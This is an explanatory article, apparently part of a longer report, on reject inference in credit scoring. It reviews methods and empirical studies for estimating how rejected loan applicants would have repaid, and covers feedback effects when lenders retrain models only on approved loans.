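The result doesn't require a lenient officer or any assumption about why outcomes are missing. It is relevant to discrimination law, where a court may ask whether a company could have used a less discriminatory procedure that served its purpose equally well. But when the test doesn't reject the current rule, the lender knows only that some possible set of missing outcomes would justify it, and that set may not be the true one.

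### Learning from agreement

De-Arteaga and colleagues instead use agreement among decision-makers. When experts would consistently reject a type of case, the method fills in the missing outcome as bad and adds the case to the training data. This gives a model some information about people whom no officer approves, which contraction cannot do.

The method depends on the experts being right when they agree. Loan officers may agree because they can all recognize a hopeless application, but they may also agree because they took the same training course or share a prejudice. LendingClub, for example, funded nobody below its minimum credit score. The rule is enough to explain that consistency, so it is no evidence that all of those applicants would have defaulted. A model trained on outcomes filled in this way would learn the platform's policy as if it were a pattern in repayment.

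### Loans from other lenders

Lenders can also check whether rejected applicants repaid other lenders. A year or two after turning people down, a lender can buy their credit-bureau records, find the applicants who got a similar loan elsewhere, and use the outcomes of those loans in its model. Barakova and colleagues evaluated this common industry practice and found that leaving out rejected applicants made default forecasts less accurate but had little effect on how well the scores ranked people. The practice therefore matters most to lenders that need accurate default probabilities.

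In some fields, another organization's records can supply exactly the missing outcome. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that predicts adverse events within 30 days but loses track of patients who go elsewhere for care. The hospital can find the events it was trying to predict by linking its records with those of other hospitals. When a lender rejects an applicant and nobody else makes that loan, the lender can only find out what happened with a different loan.

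People who got another loan are also a selected group. Suppose a lender rejects 200 applicants, 80 of them borrow elsewhere, and 16 of those default. This 20% default rate can't be assumed to hold for all 200, because the other lender may have chosen the best of them using information the first lender didn't have. Without further assumptions, the default rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the other 120 would have defaulted, to 68%, if all of them would have. The problem is worse for people with little credit history, who are less likely to find another lender. People who remain credit invisible have no bureau records to look up.

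Differences in interest rates can push the error in the opposite direction. Repaying $10,000 over three years costs about $323 a month at 10% interest and $425 at 30%. If a lender charging 10% rejects someone who can afford only the lower payment, and that person then borrows at 30%, the bureau will show a default even though they would have repaid the first lender. Loan sizes can differ too, and paying off a card with a $500 limit is weak evidence that a person could repay a $10,000 loan. These errors don't reliably cancel out, so the lender can't tell whether the default rate it takes from other lenders' loans is too high or too low.

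A lender also has to decide what counts as a default on a different product. Only about half of Blattner and Nelson's mortgage applicants had a car loan and a tenth had a home-equity line, so much of the evidence on how rejected applicants repaid came from credit cards. When Blattner and Nelson counted a single missed card payment as a default, instead of 90 days' delinquency, they identified more of the people who later fell behind on a mortgage, but also flagged many who didn't.

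### When one rule decides every case

Differences between officers' decisions are often a sign of poor management, and a lender that introduces an automated rule usually means to eliminate these differences. Once it does, applicants with the same recorded features get the same decision at every branch. The covariance between approval and the assigned officer in Chen and colleagues' formula is then zero, so the formula gives no answer. For applicants below the cutoff, the default rate could again be anything from 0 to 100%.

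The lender still has its officers' old decisions, but these were about earlier applicants in an earlier economy. Other lenders' decisions may not help much either. If those lenders buy the same credit score and set similar cutoffs, they will probably reject the same people, and the credit bureau will have no new loans on record for them.

Automated lending still produces some differences in decisions, because lenders change their cutoffs. The lender in the first scorecard example rejected everyone below 588 points. If it lowered its cutoff to 570 for three months, it would find out how people like the applicant with 573 points repay, provided nothing else that affects repayment changed at the same time. To learn how people below 570 repay, it would still have to approve some of them against its own rule.

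## Does reject inference improve credit models when its results can be checked?

A lender that applies one rule to everyone, and has no data on how its rejected applicants repaid other lenders, can still use reject inference, although Hand and Henley argue that it can't help without additional assumptions. To test whether the usual assumptions are good enough, researchers need to know how rejected applicants would have repaid, and very few have had such data.

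### The usual methods

Suppose that in one band of scores a lender approved 200 applicants and rejected 50. Of the 200, 40 defaulted, or 20%. The common methods make very different guesses about the other 50:

| Method | Defaulters among the 50 rejected |
|---|---|
| Label everyone a defaulter | 50 |
| Hard cutoff at 50% risk | 0 |
| Parcelling, factor of 1.5 | 15 |
| Reweighting | 10, by implication |
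| Self-training | No guess yet |

Labeling everyone a defaulter assumes that the old scorecard never rejected anyone who would have repaid.

With a hard cutoff, the lender labels each rejected applicant as defaulting or repaying, depending on whether their predicted risk is above a threshold, then retrains its model on all applicants. This assumes that the original model is accurate for people unlike those it was trained on.

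Parcelling uses the same scores but assigns outcomes at random within each band. The lender multiplies the band's default rate by a "prudence factor" to set the share of rejected applicants it labels as defaulters. With a default rate of 20% and a factor of 1.5, that share is 30%. The factor represents whatever made rejected applicants riskier than approved ones with the same score. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that a lender can neither estimate this factor from its data nor test it. In their experiments they set it to 1.15, a common in-house choice.

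Reweighting, or augmentation, counts each of the 200 approved applicants as 1.25 people, which assumes that the 50 rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same 20% rate.

In self-training, the lender trains a model on approved applicants, scores the rejected ones, and labels only those with the most extreme predictions. It adds them to the training data, retrains the model, and repeats. A band of applicants with a 20% risk would probably not be labeled until a later round. The method assumes that approved and rejected applicants come from the same population. They don't, so the model mislabels some rejected applicants in the first round and trains on those labels in the second.

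Some reject inference methods don't change the credit model. Crédit Agricole's internal method, Twins, built one scorecard to predict repayment and another to predict approval, then combined the two scores in a third. Ehrhardt and colleagues showed that the third scorecard is always identical to the first, because both scores are weighted sums of the same features.

### A lender that approved almost everyone

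One British lender occasionally approved nearly every applicant and absorbed the losses, so that it could build models without guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid. Crook and Banasik, in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, used its records on 12,208 people who applied in 1997. They counted an account as bad if the lender sent it for debt recovery within 12 months. The lender also recorded whom it would normally have rejected, about a third of the total. Crook and Banasik could therefore build a model without those applicants' outcomes and test it on the full range of applicants.

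Banasik and Crook found that leaving out the applicants a lender would normally have rejected barely hurt the model. A model trained only on the people the lender would normally have approved had an AUC of 0.782 among all applicants, compared with 0.784 for a model trained on everyone. Reweighting lowered the first model's AUC to 0.777. In an earlier study of the same data with their colleague Thomas, they had modeled approval and default together and found minimal improvement. Banasik and Crook suspect that the lender's normal rule was loose. Nearly 30% of the people it would have approved turned out to be bad risks, so a model trained on them already had many bad risks to learn from.

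To imitate stricter lenders, they built an approval scorecard from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh ones. They then trained new models on only the best-ranked fifth, two-fifths and so on. The old and new scorecards used partly different features, as successive scorecards usually do. Crook and Banasik report these AUCs:

| Share approved | Tested on approved applicants | Tested on all applicants | Reweighted, tested on all |
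|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.737 |
| 40% | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.710 |
| 60% | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| 80% | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| 100% | 0.805 | 0.805 | |

At the strictest cutoff, training on approved applicants alone lowered the AUC by 0.023, and part of that drop must come from having only a fifth as many training cases. Testing on approved applicants alone overstated the AUC by 0.083. Reweighting didn't improve the ranking at any cutoff and made it much worse at the two strictest. The hard cutoff method, which Crook and Banasik call "both useless and harmless", changed the share of applicants classified correctly by less than half a percentage point.

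In a follow-up study, Banasik and Crook tested whether reweighting would help models with fewer features more. With 26 features and 20% of applicants approved, a model trained only on approved applicants classified 69.1% of all applicants correctly, compared with 74.4% for a model trained on everyone. Knowing the missing outcomes would have raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, but reweighting lowered it to 68.5%. Reweighting did help the smallest of the 23 model sizes, which had four features, but the researchers remained doubtful.

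They also split the shortfall into two parts. A model trained on approved applicants may rank people badly, or its cutoff may be wrong because defaults are rarer among approved applicants than among all applicants. With 40% approved, correcting the cutoff would have gained 3.1 points and correcting the ranking another 1.4. With 20% approved, most of the shortfall came from the ranking in this study but from the cutoff in the earlier one, which had coded the features differently. Crook and Banasik had already concluded that lenders would gain more from a good estimate of the default rate among all applicants than from adjusting many coefficients.

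Models with similar accuracy can also reject different people. The models trained on the best fifth and on everyone each predicted that 1,076 people in the test sample would default, but only 758 people were flagged by both. The model trained on everyone correctly identified 72 more defaulters, but it would have turned away 318 people whom the other model would have approved.

### Stricter cutoffs at Crédit Agricole

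Ehrhardt and colleagues ran a larger but less direct test at Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, a major European lender. They used about 200,000 loans made through a consumer electronics partner and about 30,000 each from a sports company and the lender's website. Between 2% and 6% of the borrowers were bad risks. The researchers simulated a stricter cutoff, hid the outcomes of everyone below it, and compared each method's predictions with what had happened. All the borrowers had passed the lender's normal screening, so the test can't show how the methods would work on people it rejects.

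No method was reliably better than ignoring the hidden borrowers. The methods' ranking changed with the portfolio and the cutoff, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers think this explains why earlier studies disagreed, since many had tested a single portfolio at a single rejection rate.

They also tried the methods on simulated data for which logistic regression was the right model. Ignoring rejected applicants worked well, as theory predicts, while reweighting and parcelling did significantly worse as the cutoff rose. A model that assumed bell-shaped features did better than logistic regression at high cutoffs, but the simulated features did follow bell curves. On the real loans, a comparable model was less accurate than logistic regression at low cutoffs and showed some promise at high ones.

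They advise using only the loans that were made, unless the lender has real information about rejected applicants or about how it chose whom to reject. This applies to logistic regression and similar models. Selection can bias decision trees even when outcomes are missing at random, so a lender that uses them may have more to gain from reject inference.

### Self-training at Monedo

Monedo used such a model, and it also approved a random sample of applications without scoring them. Kozodoi and colleagues studied its small loans in Spain from 2013 to 2019, using data on 39,579 approved applications, 18,047 rejected ones, and the 1,967 in the random sample. Each application had 2,409 features, more than half of them from bank transactions. Three of the five authors worked at Monedo when they did the research.

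The file can't reflect Monedo's usual mix of applicants, because it contains more than twice as many approved applications as rejected ones, and Monedo historically approved only 20% to 40%. If 39% of approved applicants and 66% of the random sample defaulted, then at those approval rates 73% to 84% of rejected applicants would have defaulted.

The researchers trained a model with each method and tested it on the random sample. The last column gives the default rate among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over approval rates of 20% to 40%:

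| Method | AUC | Default rate if approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Label by credit bureau rating | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| The authors' method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Labeling every rejected applicant a defaulter did the most harm, even though roughly three-quarters or more of those labels were probably right. The wrong labels went to creditworthy people with low scores on the old scorecard, so the new model learned to imitate the old one. For parcelling, the researchers tried prudence factors of 1, 2 and 3 and chose 1, which treats rejected applicants as no riskier than approved ones with the same score.

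The authors' own method, bias-aware self-learning, is a more cautious version of self-training:

1. It filters the rejected applicants with an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one person from the rest. Unusual people need few. The forest learns from approved applicants, and the method can drop the rejected applicants least like them, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those most like them, because they add little.
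2. It draws a random 30% of the remaining rejected applicants and scores them with a logistic regression. It labels the safest 1% as repayers and the riskiest 2% as defaulters, since defaults are more common among rejected applicants. Later rounds keep the same score thresholds.
3. It adds these people to the training data and trains the actual scorecard, a gradient boosting model.
4. It estimates the new scorecard's performance on a mix of approved and rejected applicants. It stops when the estimate no longer improves, when no confident predictions remain, or after five rounds, and keeps the best scorecard.

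The researchers deliberately chose a weak model, logistic regression, for the labeling. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those from gradient boosting, which tend to be too close to 0 or 1. Logistic regression can also extend a trend beyond the values it has seen, which the decision trees in gradient boosting can't do.

The first round would label only about 160 people if it were applied to all 18,047 rejected applicants. In the researchers' simulations, labeling every rejected applicant made the training data representative but usually gave worse scorecards, because so many labels were wrong. The best versions labeled 3% to 9% of rejected applicants.

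On Monedo's data, ordinary self-training had an AUC of 0.806 and a default rate of 23.9%. Filtering lowered the default rate more than any other single change, to 23.1%, although the chosen setting removed only the 1% of rejected applicants least like the approved ones. Switching to logistic regression to assign the labels raised AUC the most.

The full method would save a lender a meaningful amount of money compared with ignoring rejected applicants, but the measured difference comes from few borrowers. If Monedo approved 30% of the random sample, it would make about 590 loans, and lowering the default rate from 23.9% to 22.1% would prevent about 10 defaults. The gains in AUC and in this default rate were statistically significant in the paper's tests, but those tests compared 100 results that all reused the same 1,967 applicants. Testing the method on another lender's random sample would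 be a stronger check.

In simulations where 70% of applicants were bad risks, the method helped only if the lender approved less than about 20% of applicants. It helped most when 2% to 5% of approved applicants defaulted, and less when good and bad applicants had similar features. Monedo had a higher approval rate and a 39% default rate, so the simulations don't explain its result well. The number of features may matter more. The simulated applicants had only a handful, and on Monedo's data the gains were modest with few features and largest with more than 2,000.

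### Defenders, sceptics and a different yardstick

*Reject Inference*, a conference abstract, reports that some researchers attribute any benefit of reject inference to chance, while others consider it good practice that brings moderate gains. Tests with real outcomes support the sceptics on traditional methods, none of which clearly beat ignoring rejected applicants in Edinburgh or at Crédit Agricole. The best of them raised AUC by 0.006 at Monedo. The evidence for newer methods is stronger but depends heavily on one lender. Bücker's analysis of the German bank casts similar doubt on corrections for unrecorded reasons behind approvals.

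The abstract also raises the question of fairness, which accuracy tests don't measure. If lenders unfairly rejected many people from one group, training the next model on outcomes guessed from those decisions could make it more unfair.

In *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) defend reject inference but argue that AUC on approved applicants is the wrong way to judge it. Their method, confident inlier extrapolation, resembles Monedo's. In each round, it trains one isolation forest on known repayers and another on known defaulters. It labels a rejected applicant only if that person looks typical of one of these groups and a separate model predicts the label with high confidence.

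Ribeiro and Raimundo judge the result by a measure called kickout. Suppose the original model approves 100 people with known outcomes, 10 of whom defaulted. The researchers then add rejected applicants to the pool and let the new model choose whom to approve. If it drops 5 of the 10 defaulters and 15 of the 90 repayers, the kickout is 5/10 − 15/90, or 0.33. A high value means that the new model dropped a much larger share of the defaulters than of the repayers. They average kickout over approval rates from 1% to 100%.

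On LendingClub loans from 2009 to 2012, models that ignored rejected applicants had the highest AUC in most years. The new method was less than 1% behind in many of them and had the best average kickout in most years. On a second dataset of 307,507 loans with simulated rejections, further rounds of labeling raised the kickout and lowered the AUC. The researchers accept this trade-off because they consider kickout more relevant. In that experiment, they gave kickout ten times the weight of AUC when choosing which round's model to keep, so a good kickout result is partly due to how they chose the model.

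Kickout, however, counts the defaulters who lose their places but doesn't measure whether the rejected applicants who replace them would repay. If five other defaulters replaced the five in the example, the kickout would be just as high. LendingClub's rejected applicants also have only nine recorded features, so the researchers filled in others from similar borrowers. Mansouri notes that the two files record credit scores differently, so even the features they share don't always match.

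AUC on approved applicants is no more reliable a guide. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, the paper that introduced kickout, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) trained models with different settings and ranked them twice, by AUC on approved applicants and by AUC on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so a lender using the usual test, AUC on approved applicants, would have been choosing among those models almost at random.

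### Testing with simulated outcomes

Kozodoi and colleagues therefore also tried to repair the test itself. Their Bayesian evaluation works on a sample of approved and rejected applicants in the same proportions as in the full pool:

1. Approved applicants keep their real outcomes.
2. Each rejected applicant gets a probability of default from an older score, such as the one the lender used to reject them.
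3. A computer draws an outcome for each rejected applicant with that probability, as if tossing a weighted coin.
4. It calculates the new scorecard's AUC, or any other measure, on the whole sample.
5. It repeats the draw at least 100 times and averages the results, stopping once the average settles.

Suppose a new scorecard would approve 100 people from the sample. The lender had approved 60 of them before, and 6 defaulted. It had rejected the other 40, and the old score gives each a 40% risk. The draws will assign defaults to 16 of those 40 on average, so the estimated default rate is 22%. A test on only the previously approved applicants would show 6 defaults in 60, or 10%.

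The old score needn't be very accurate to be useful. If the 40 rejected applicants had a true default risk of 60%, the overall default rate would be 30%, and 22% would still be a better estimate than 10%. But if they were as safe as the people the lender approved, 10% would be right and the Bayesian estimate of 22% would be too high.

Ehrhardt and colleagues' warning against testing on filled-in outcomes applies here too, but at Monedo the random sample made a check possible. These are the typical errors, measured as the root mean squared difference between each estimate and the result on the random sample:

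| Test | Error in AUC | Error in default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Approved applicants, reweighted | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

A standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.01 for an AUC measured on 1,967 people, so the remaining error is hardly larger than the uncertainty in the benchmark. The improvement was smaller in the simulations, where the error in the default rate fell from 20 percentage points to 9.

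The sample has to resemble the people who will apply. If it contains too few rejected applicants, or they come from a different period, the estimate moves back toward the misleading one. The lender must also keep data on people it turned down, which raises privacy questions.

### What the gains are worth

To put a price on both methods, Kozodoi and colleagues assumed an average loan of $375 with a charge of 17.33%, figures from the US small-loan market and not Monedo's own. A borrower then owes about $440. If the lender loses half of that in a default, the average profit per loan is

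440 × (1 − 0.5 × default rate) − 375

They report that better training adds $2.97 per loan. By this formula, $2.97 is the gain over reweighting, which had a default rate 1.35 points higher. The gain over ignoring rejected applicants would be about $3.90.

For evaluation, the paper estimates a gain of $29.27 per loan for a hypothetical lender that uses its test results to decide what share of applicants to approve. This is 7.8 cents per dollar lent, which is inconsistent with the paper's statement that the gain is at most 5.67 cents. The journal version puts the maximum at 5.76 cents for evaluation and 2.07 cents for training. The exact gain is therefore uncertain, but it is larger for evaluation than for training in every version.

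The formula shows how much a bad test can cost. The lender breaks even at a default rate of about 30%. Suppose its test estimates a 25% default rate if it approves half of all applicants, but the true rate is 35%. The lender expects to earn $10 per loan but loses $12. A slightly better ranking of applicants would not make up for that. A more accurate test has no advantage if defaults cost the lender very little or nearly everything, because any test then leads to the same choice. The lender should approve as many applicants as possible in the first case and as few as possible in the second.

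### Why repairing the test paid better

There was more to correct in testing than in training. Training on approved applicants lowered the AUC of Monedo's model by perhaps 0.02, judging by the best method, while the usual test was off by 0.12. The British data show the same pattern at the strictest cutoff, with a loss of 0.023 from training and an error of 0.083 from testing.

An old score is also better suited to testing a new scorecard than to training one. Training is meant to capture how rejected applicants' features relate to repayment, and outcomes drawn from an old score add no information beyond what that score already contains. A test mainly requires the right mix of safe and risky people. The lender knows the features of everyone who applied, so even rough probabilities can restore much of that mix. Mistakes about individuals partly cancel out in a test's averages, whereas a scorecard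 in training learns from each wrong label.

Bayesian evaluation works only if the old score is roughly right about rejected applicants as a group. It would not have helped the lender that replaced its loan officer with a model, because outcomes drawn from that model's predictions would only have confirmed them. Monedo approved loans automatically, which left little room for staff to act on impressions they did not record. When Kozodoi and colleagues simulated staff who overrode the scorecard for hidden reasons, Bayesian evaluation became less accurate but was still more accurate than testing on approved applicants alone. In the same simulations, modeling approval and default together produced better scorecards than self-training once staff overrode more than about 20% of decisions.

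## What happens when a model is retrained on the outcomes of its own approvals?

Lenders usually retrain a scorecard every year or so on newer loans, which went to people the previous model approved. Over several rounds, retraining corrects the mistake of approving people who can't repay, because their defaults appear in the new data. But if the model rejects someone who would have repaid, the lender never finds out, and the next model's training data contain no record of the mistake.

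### Which mistakes last

Suppose a lender starts lending to a group it has no experience with. It will stop if more than 15% of the first 20 loans default, which means four or more defaults. If the group's true default rate is p, the chance that it passes is the binomial probability of at most three defaults:

Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20−k), for k from 0 to 3

| True default rate | Right decision | Chance of the wrong one | What happens next |
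|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Keep lending | 13% | No new loans, so the error stays |
| 25% | Stop | 23% | Later loans expose the error |

The lender is more likely to wrongly accept the risky group than to wrongly reject the safer one, but further lending corrects that mistake. A risky group that passes has had about 2.5 defaults on average in its first 20 loans, and the next 80 loans add about 20 more. After 100 loans its default rate is around 22%, and the lender stops lending to it. When the lender wrongly rejects the safer group, that group has had at least four defaults in 20 loans, and its record stays the same because it gets no more loans.

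Retraining a model on the outcomes of its own approvals distorts the records even if the first loans were a fair sample. Take 100 groups that all have a true default rate of 10%. About 13 have so many early defaults by chance that the model shuts them out, and without new loans their average recorded rate stays at 22%. The other 87 start with an average of about 8%, also by chance, and further loans bring them up to 10%. The average recorded rate across all 100 groups therefore rises from 10% to 11.6%.

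Checking more often makes this worse. If the lender applies the same 15% limit again after 40 loans, it shuts out another four of the 100 groups. Waiting for 200 loans reduces the chance of wrongly excluding a 10% group to about 1%. But a lender has few loans to people with little or no credit history, so it is most likely to make this mistake with them. Even without an explicit stopping rule, a few unlucky loans can push a model's predicted risk for a kind of applicant above the cutoff, and then the lender stops approving them.

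### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes retraining as the standard response to all sorts of distribution shift. But sometimes the model itself causes the shift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Another example is applicants sending extra texts to get a loan.

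They write D(θ) for the population of features and outcomes that results when a lender uses a model with parameters θ. Each time it retrains, the lender picks the parameters that fit the population its last model produced:

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(current))

If this returns the model the lender already has, the model is *performatively stable*, and retraining again changes nothing.

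Suppose a lender predicts a single default rate θ for a group and sets the interest rate from that prediction. If it predicted no risk, 10% would default. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises payments enough to add half a point to the default rate, so the actual rate is 0.10 + 0.5θ. If the lender starts by predicting 10%, it sees 15% default. As it keeps retraining on the results, the default rate rises to 17.5%, then 18.75%, and eventually settles at 20%. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points instead, the predictions would go from 10% to 22% to 36% and keep rising until everyone defaulted.

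Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the population moves when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how strongly a change in the data or the parameters can alter the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ, so the gap keeps shrinking if this ratio is below 1. With squared errors, as in the example, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio equals ε. A response of 0.5 therefore meets the condition and a response of 1.2 doesn't.

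When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, nobody defaults if the predicted default rate is at least 50%, and everybody defaults if it is lower. The retrained prediction then alternates between 0% and 100% forever.

A stable model also isn't necessarily the best one. When the lender predicts a 20% default rate, it is right on average, but twice as many people default as would if it predicted zero and charged less. Even its average squared error is worse, at 0.16 compared with 0.10. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under similar conditions, stable models are close to the best ones if the population responds only weakly to the model's predictions.

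### Settling on the wrong model

This theory assumes that the lender sees all of D(θ), including whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) drop that assumption and study retraining when the lender applies a strict cutoff and sees repayment only for approved applicants. They prove that one round of retraining can then move the model as far from the right one as the allowed parameters permit, even if the population never changes.

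Their proof is a small example in which every applicant would repay. The only feature, x, is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model predicts the chance of repayment as

1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

where θ can be anything from 0 to a maximum B, and the lender approves anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%. The formula has no constant term, so raising the prediction for one group lowers it for the other.

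If the lender could see everyone's repayment, the average loss, using the usual measure for logistic regression, would be

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this expression is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) − 0.1, which is at least 0.4, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0. The model with θ = 0 predicts 50% for everyone, and the lender approves them all.

Now suppose the lender starts with any θ above zero. It approves only the applicants with x = 1, and all of them repay. The loss on these loans is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so the retrained model has θ = B. Retraining again gives the same answer. If B is 5, the two models compare as follows:

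| θ | Predicted repayment, x = −1 | Predicted repayment, x = 1 | Approved | Loss on approved applicants | Loss on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 10% | 0.007 | 4.5 |

The model with θ = 5 looks nearly perfect when judged on the loans it approved, but it rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The example is artificial, since a model with a constant term could have predicted a high chance of repayment for everyone. But further retraining doesn't correct the formula, because the lender never approves anyone whose repayment would contradict it.

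### Preparing for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the features of rejected applicants and assuming the worst about their repayment. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of repayment. Let ℓ₀ be the model's loss if the person defaults, ℓ₁ its loss if the person repays, and Δ the difference ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. If the true chance of repayment is α, the expected loss is ℓ₀ + αΔ. This is a straight line in α, so it is greatest at one of the two limits. The method replaces it with a smooth expression that is always a little higher than that maximum:

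ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

The training loss for approved applicants stays the same. Training now also penalizes the model for confidently predicting that people the lender has never approved would default, because they might have repaid.

In the two-point example, the lender could use limits of 0 and 1, which require no assumptions. Minimizing the new loss then gives θ ≈ 0.11, far closer to the right value of 0 than to 5. The predicted chances of repayment are 47% and 53%. But the cutoff is 50%, so the lender would still reject the same 90% of applicants, even though its parameter is close to the right value.

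Narrower limits require an assumption about how quickly repayment can change between similar people. Suppose applicants at a cutoff of 588 points repay 90% of the time, and the lender assumes that a ten-point difference in score changes this rate by at most five percentage points. An applicant with 573 points then has between an 82.5% and a 97.5% chance of repaying. At 500 points, the range is 46% to 100%. If the lender rejects everyone below the cutoff, it can't check this assumption using approved applicants alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated the rate of change from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

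They prove that the method stays within a certain distance of the model the lender would get with full information, but not that it settles on one model. The guaranteed distance is smaller if the lender rejects fewer people or has narrower limits. In a simulation based on FICO scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the method ended closer to the full-information model than any alternative they tested. Reusing data from earlier rounds was barely better than training only on the latest approvals.

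The simulation results are encouraging, but the researchers gave the method the correct maximum rate of change. When they supplied half that value, the guarantee may no longer have applied, yet the final model came even closer to the full-information one, at a distance of 0.159 instead of 0.212. But the average loss was 0.336 in both cases.

### Better figures from worse data

*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested reject inference methods over repeated rounds of retraining, using two kinds of model and three real datasets. Accuracy, the share of cases the model classifies correctly, improved, but recall, best understood here as the share of defaulters the model catches, fell sharply. A lender watching its own reports may still think that retraining is working.

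Record-keeping alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a lender begins with outcomes for 1,000 people, 220 of whom defaulted. Its model would approve 800 of them, including 100 defaulters, and reject 200, including the other 120. Each later round brings 1,000 similar applicants, but the lender can add only the 800 it approves to its records. The model never changes:

| Records | Cases | Accuracy | Defaulters caught |
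|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 1,000 | 82.0% | 120 of 220 (55%) |
| After one more round | 1,800 | 84.4% | 120 of 320 (38%) |
| After two more rounds | 2,600 | 85.4% | 120 of 420 (29%) |

Measured accuracy rises because the lender's records gain only applicants the model approved, and the model is right about 87.5% of those but only 60% of the ones it rejects. Measured recall falls because every defaulter added to the records is one the model missed. Among all applicants, accuracy is still 82% and recall is still 55%. Retraining may then make the model itself worse. The share of defaulters in the training data has fallen from 22% to 16%, so a new model may underestimate risk and approve people it should reject.

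Scarone and Baeza-Yates broke the feedback loop by having the lender approve a small fraction of the applicants it would have rejected. Approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to show how serious the problem was, at almost no cost in their experiments. Accuracy was highest without these extra approvals, but the lender screened out defaulters better with them. In the example, approving 5% of the 200 rejected applicants adds ten loans, about six of which default. The model was right to reject only those six, so the extra loans lower its recorded accuracy even though they supply the missing evidence.

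Their earlier paper, *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025), describes another way retraining can mislead observers. A simulated bank trained a model on a random sample of 6,000 to 60,000 borrowers, then in each later round added only the applicants it approved to its training data. The researchers compared it with an "oracle" that had every applicant's outcome. The bank's accuracy slipped in most cases, but its recall rose steadily and its precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, stayed level or improved slightly. They argue that an outside observer would conclude that the system was improving and might blame the lower accuracy on a change in the market.

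The two papers seem to disagree about both accuracy and recall. This may be partly because the 2025 paper defines a positive outcome as repayment, which makes recall the share of good borrowers the bank approves. In the example above, that share also rises in the lender's records, from 90% to 96%. But the paper doesn't seem to use this definition throughout. It reports a model with 81% accuracy and 35% recall on a file of Taiwanese credit card customers, 78% of whom repaid. A model that recognized only 35% of the repayers would be right less than half the time, so this recall must refer to defaulters. That makes the direction of the paper's later trends hard to interpret. The 2026 result is easier to reconcile with what a lender's records would show.

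The 2025 paper also reports that counting each wrongful rejection as five times as bad as a wrongful approval reduced accuracy on its LendingClub data only from 97.3% to 96.1%. This result is unlikely to carry over to real applications, because 97% accuracy is implausibly high for predicting default and the data may include information recorded after the loans were made.

### Loans change borrowers

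A lender's decision can also change how an applicant looks to its next model. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a lender whose borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change in score is

ρ × gain from repaying − (1 − ρ) × loss from defaulting

The lender's expected profit has the same form but usually a different break-even point. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 and adds 50 points to the borrower's score, while a default costs the lender 4 and the borrower 100 points:

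| Chance of repayment | Lender's average profit | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +0.25 | +27.5 |
| 75% | −0.25 | +12.5 |
| 60% | −1.00 | −10 |

The lender makes money on applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, while borrowers benefit on average if their chance is at least 67%. Lending more to applicants between these points would help them at the lender's expense, and lending more to those below 67% would hurt both. Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximizing lender won't lower a group's average score as long as the lender's break-even point is higher than the borrowers'. A rule requiring equal approval rates for two groups, or equal approval rates among people in each group who would repay, can raise the disadvantaged group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them, depending on how far it lowers that group's cutoff.

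Extra lending is more likely to help a group if the lender underestimates its members' ability to repay, as it does when it shuts the group out after an unlucky first 20 loans. The paper follows borrowers for only one round and assumes that rejection leaves a score unchanged. A credit-invisible person who is turned down may still have no record at the next application, while one who gets a loan that the lender reports will have a payment history by then.

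In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo ask whether the lender might also gain from lending more fairly. They compare policies that each offer the best available trade-off between fairness and the lender's losses on existing data. Once borrowers' scores have changed, a fairer policy can cost the lender less than one it originally preferred. If the fairer policy never lowers any group's approval rate, this happens when disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point would later cost the lender less if approved than if rejected. If it can also lower the advantaged group's approval rate, the lender's gain on one group must exceed its loss on the other.

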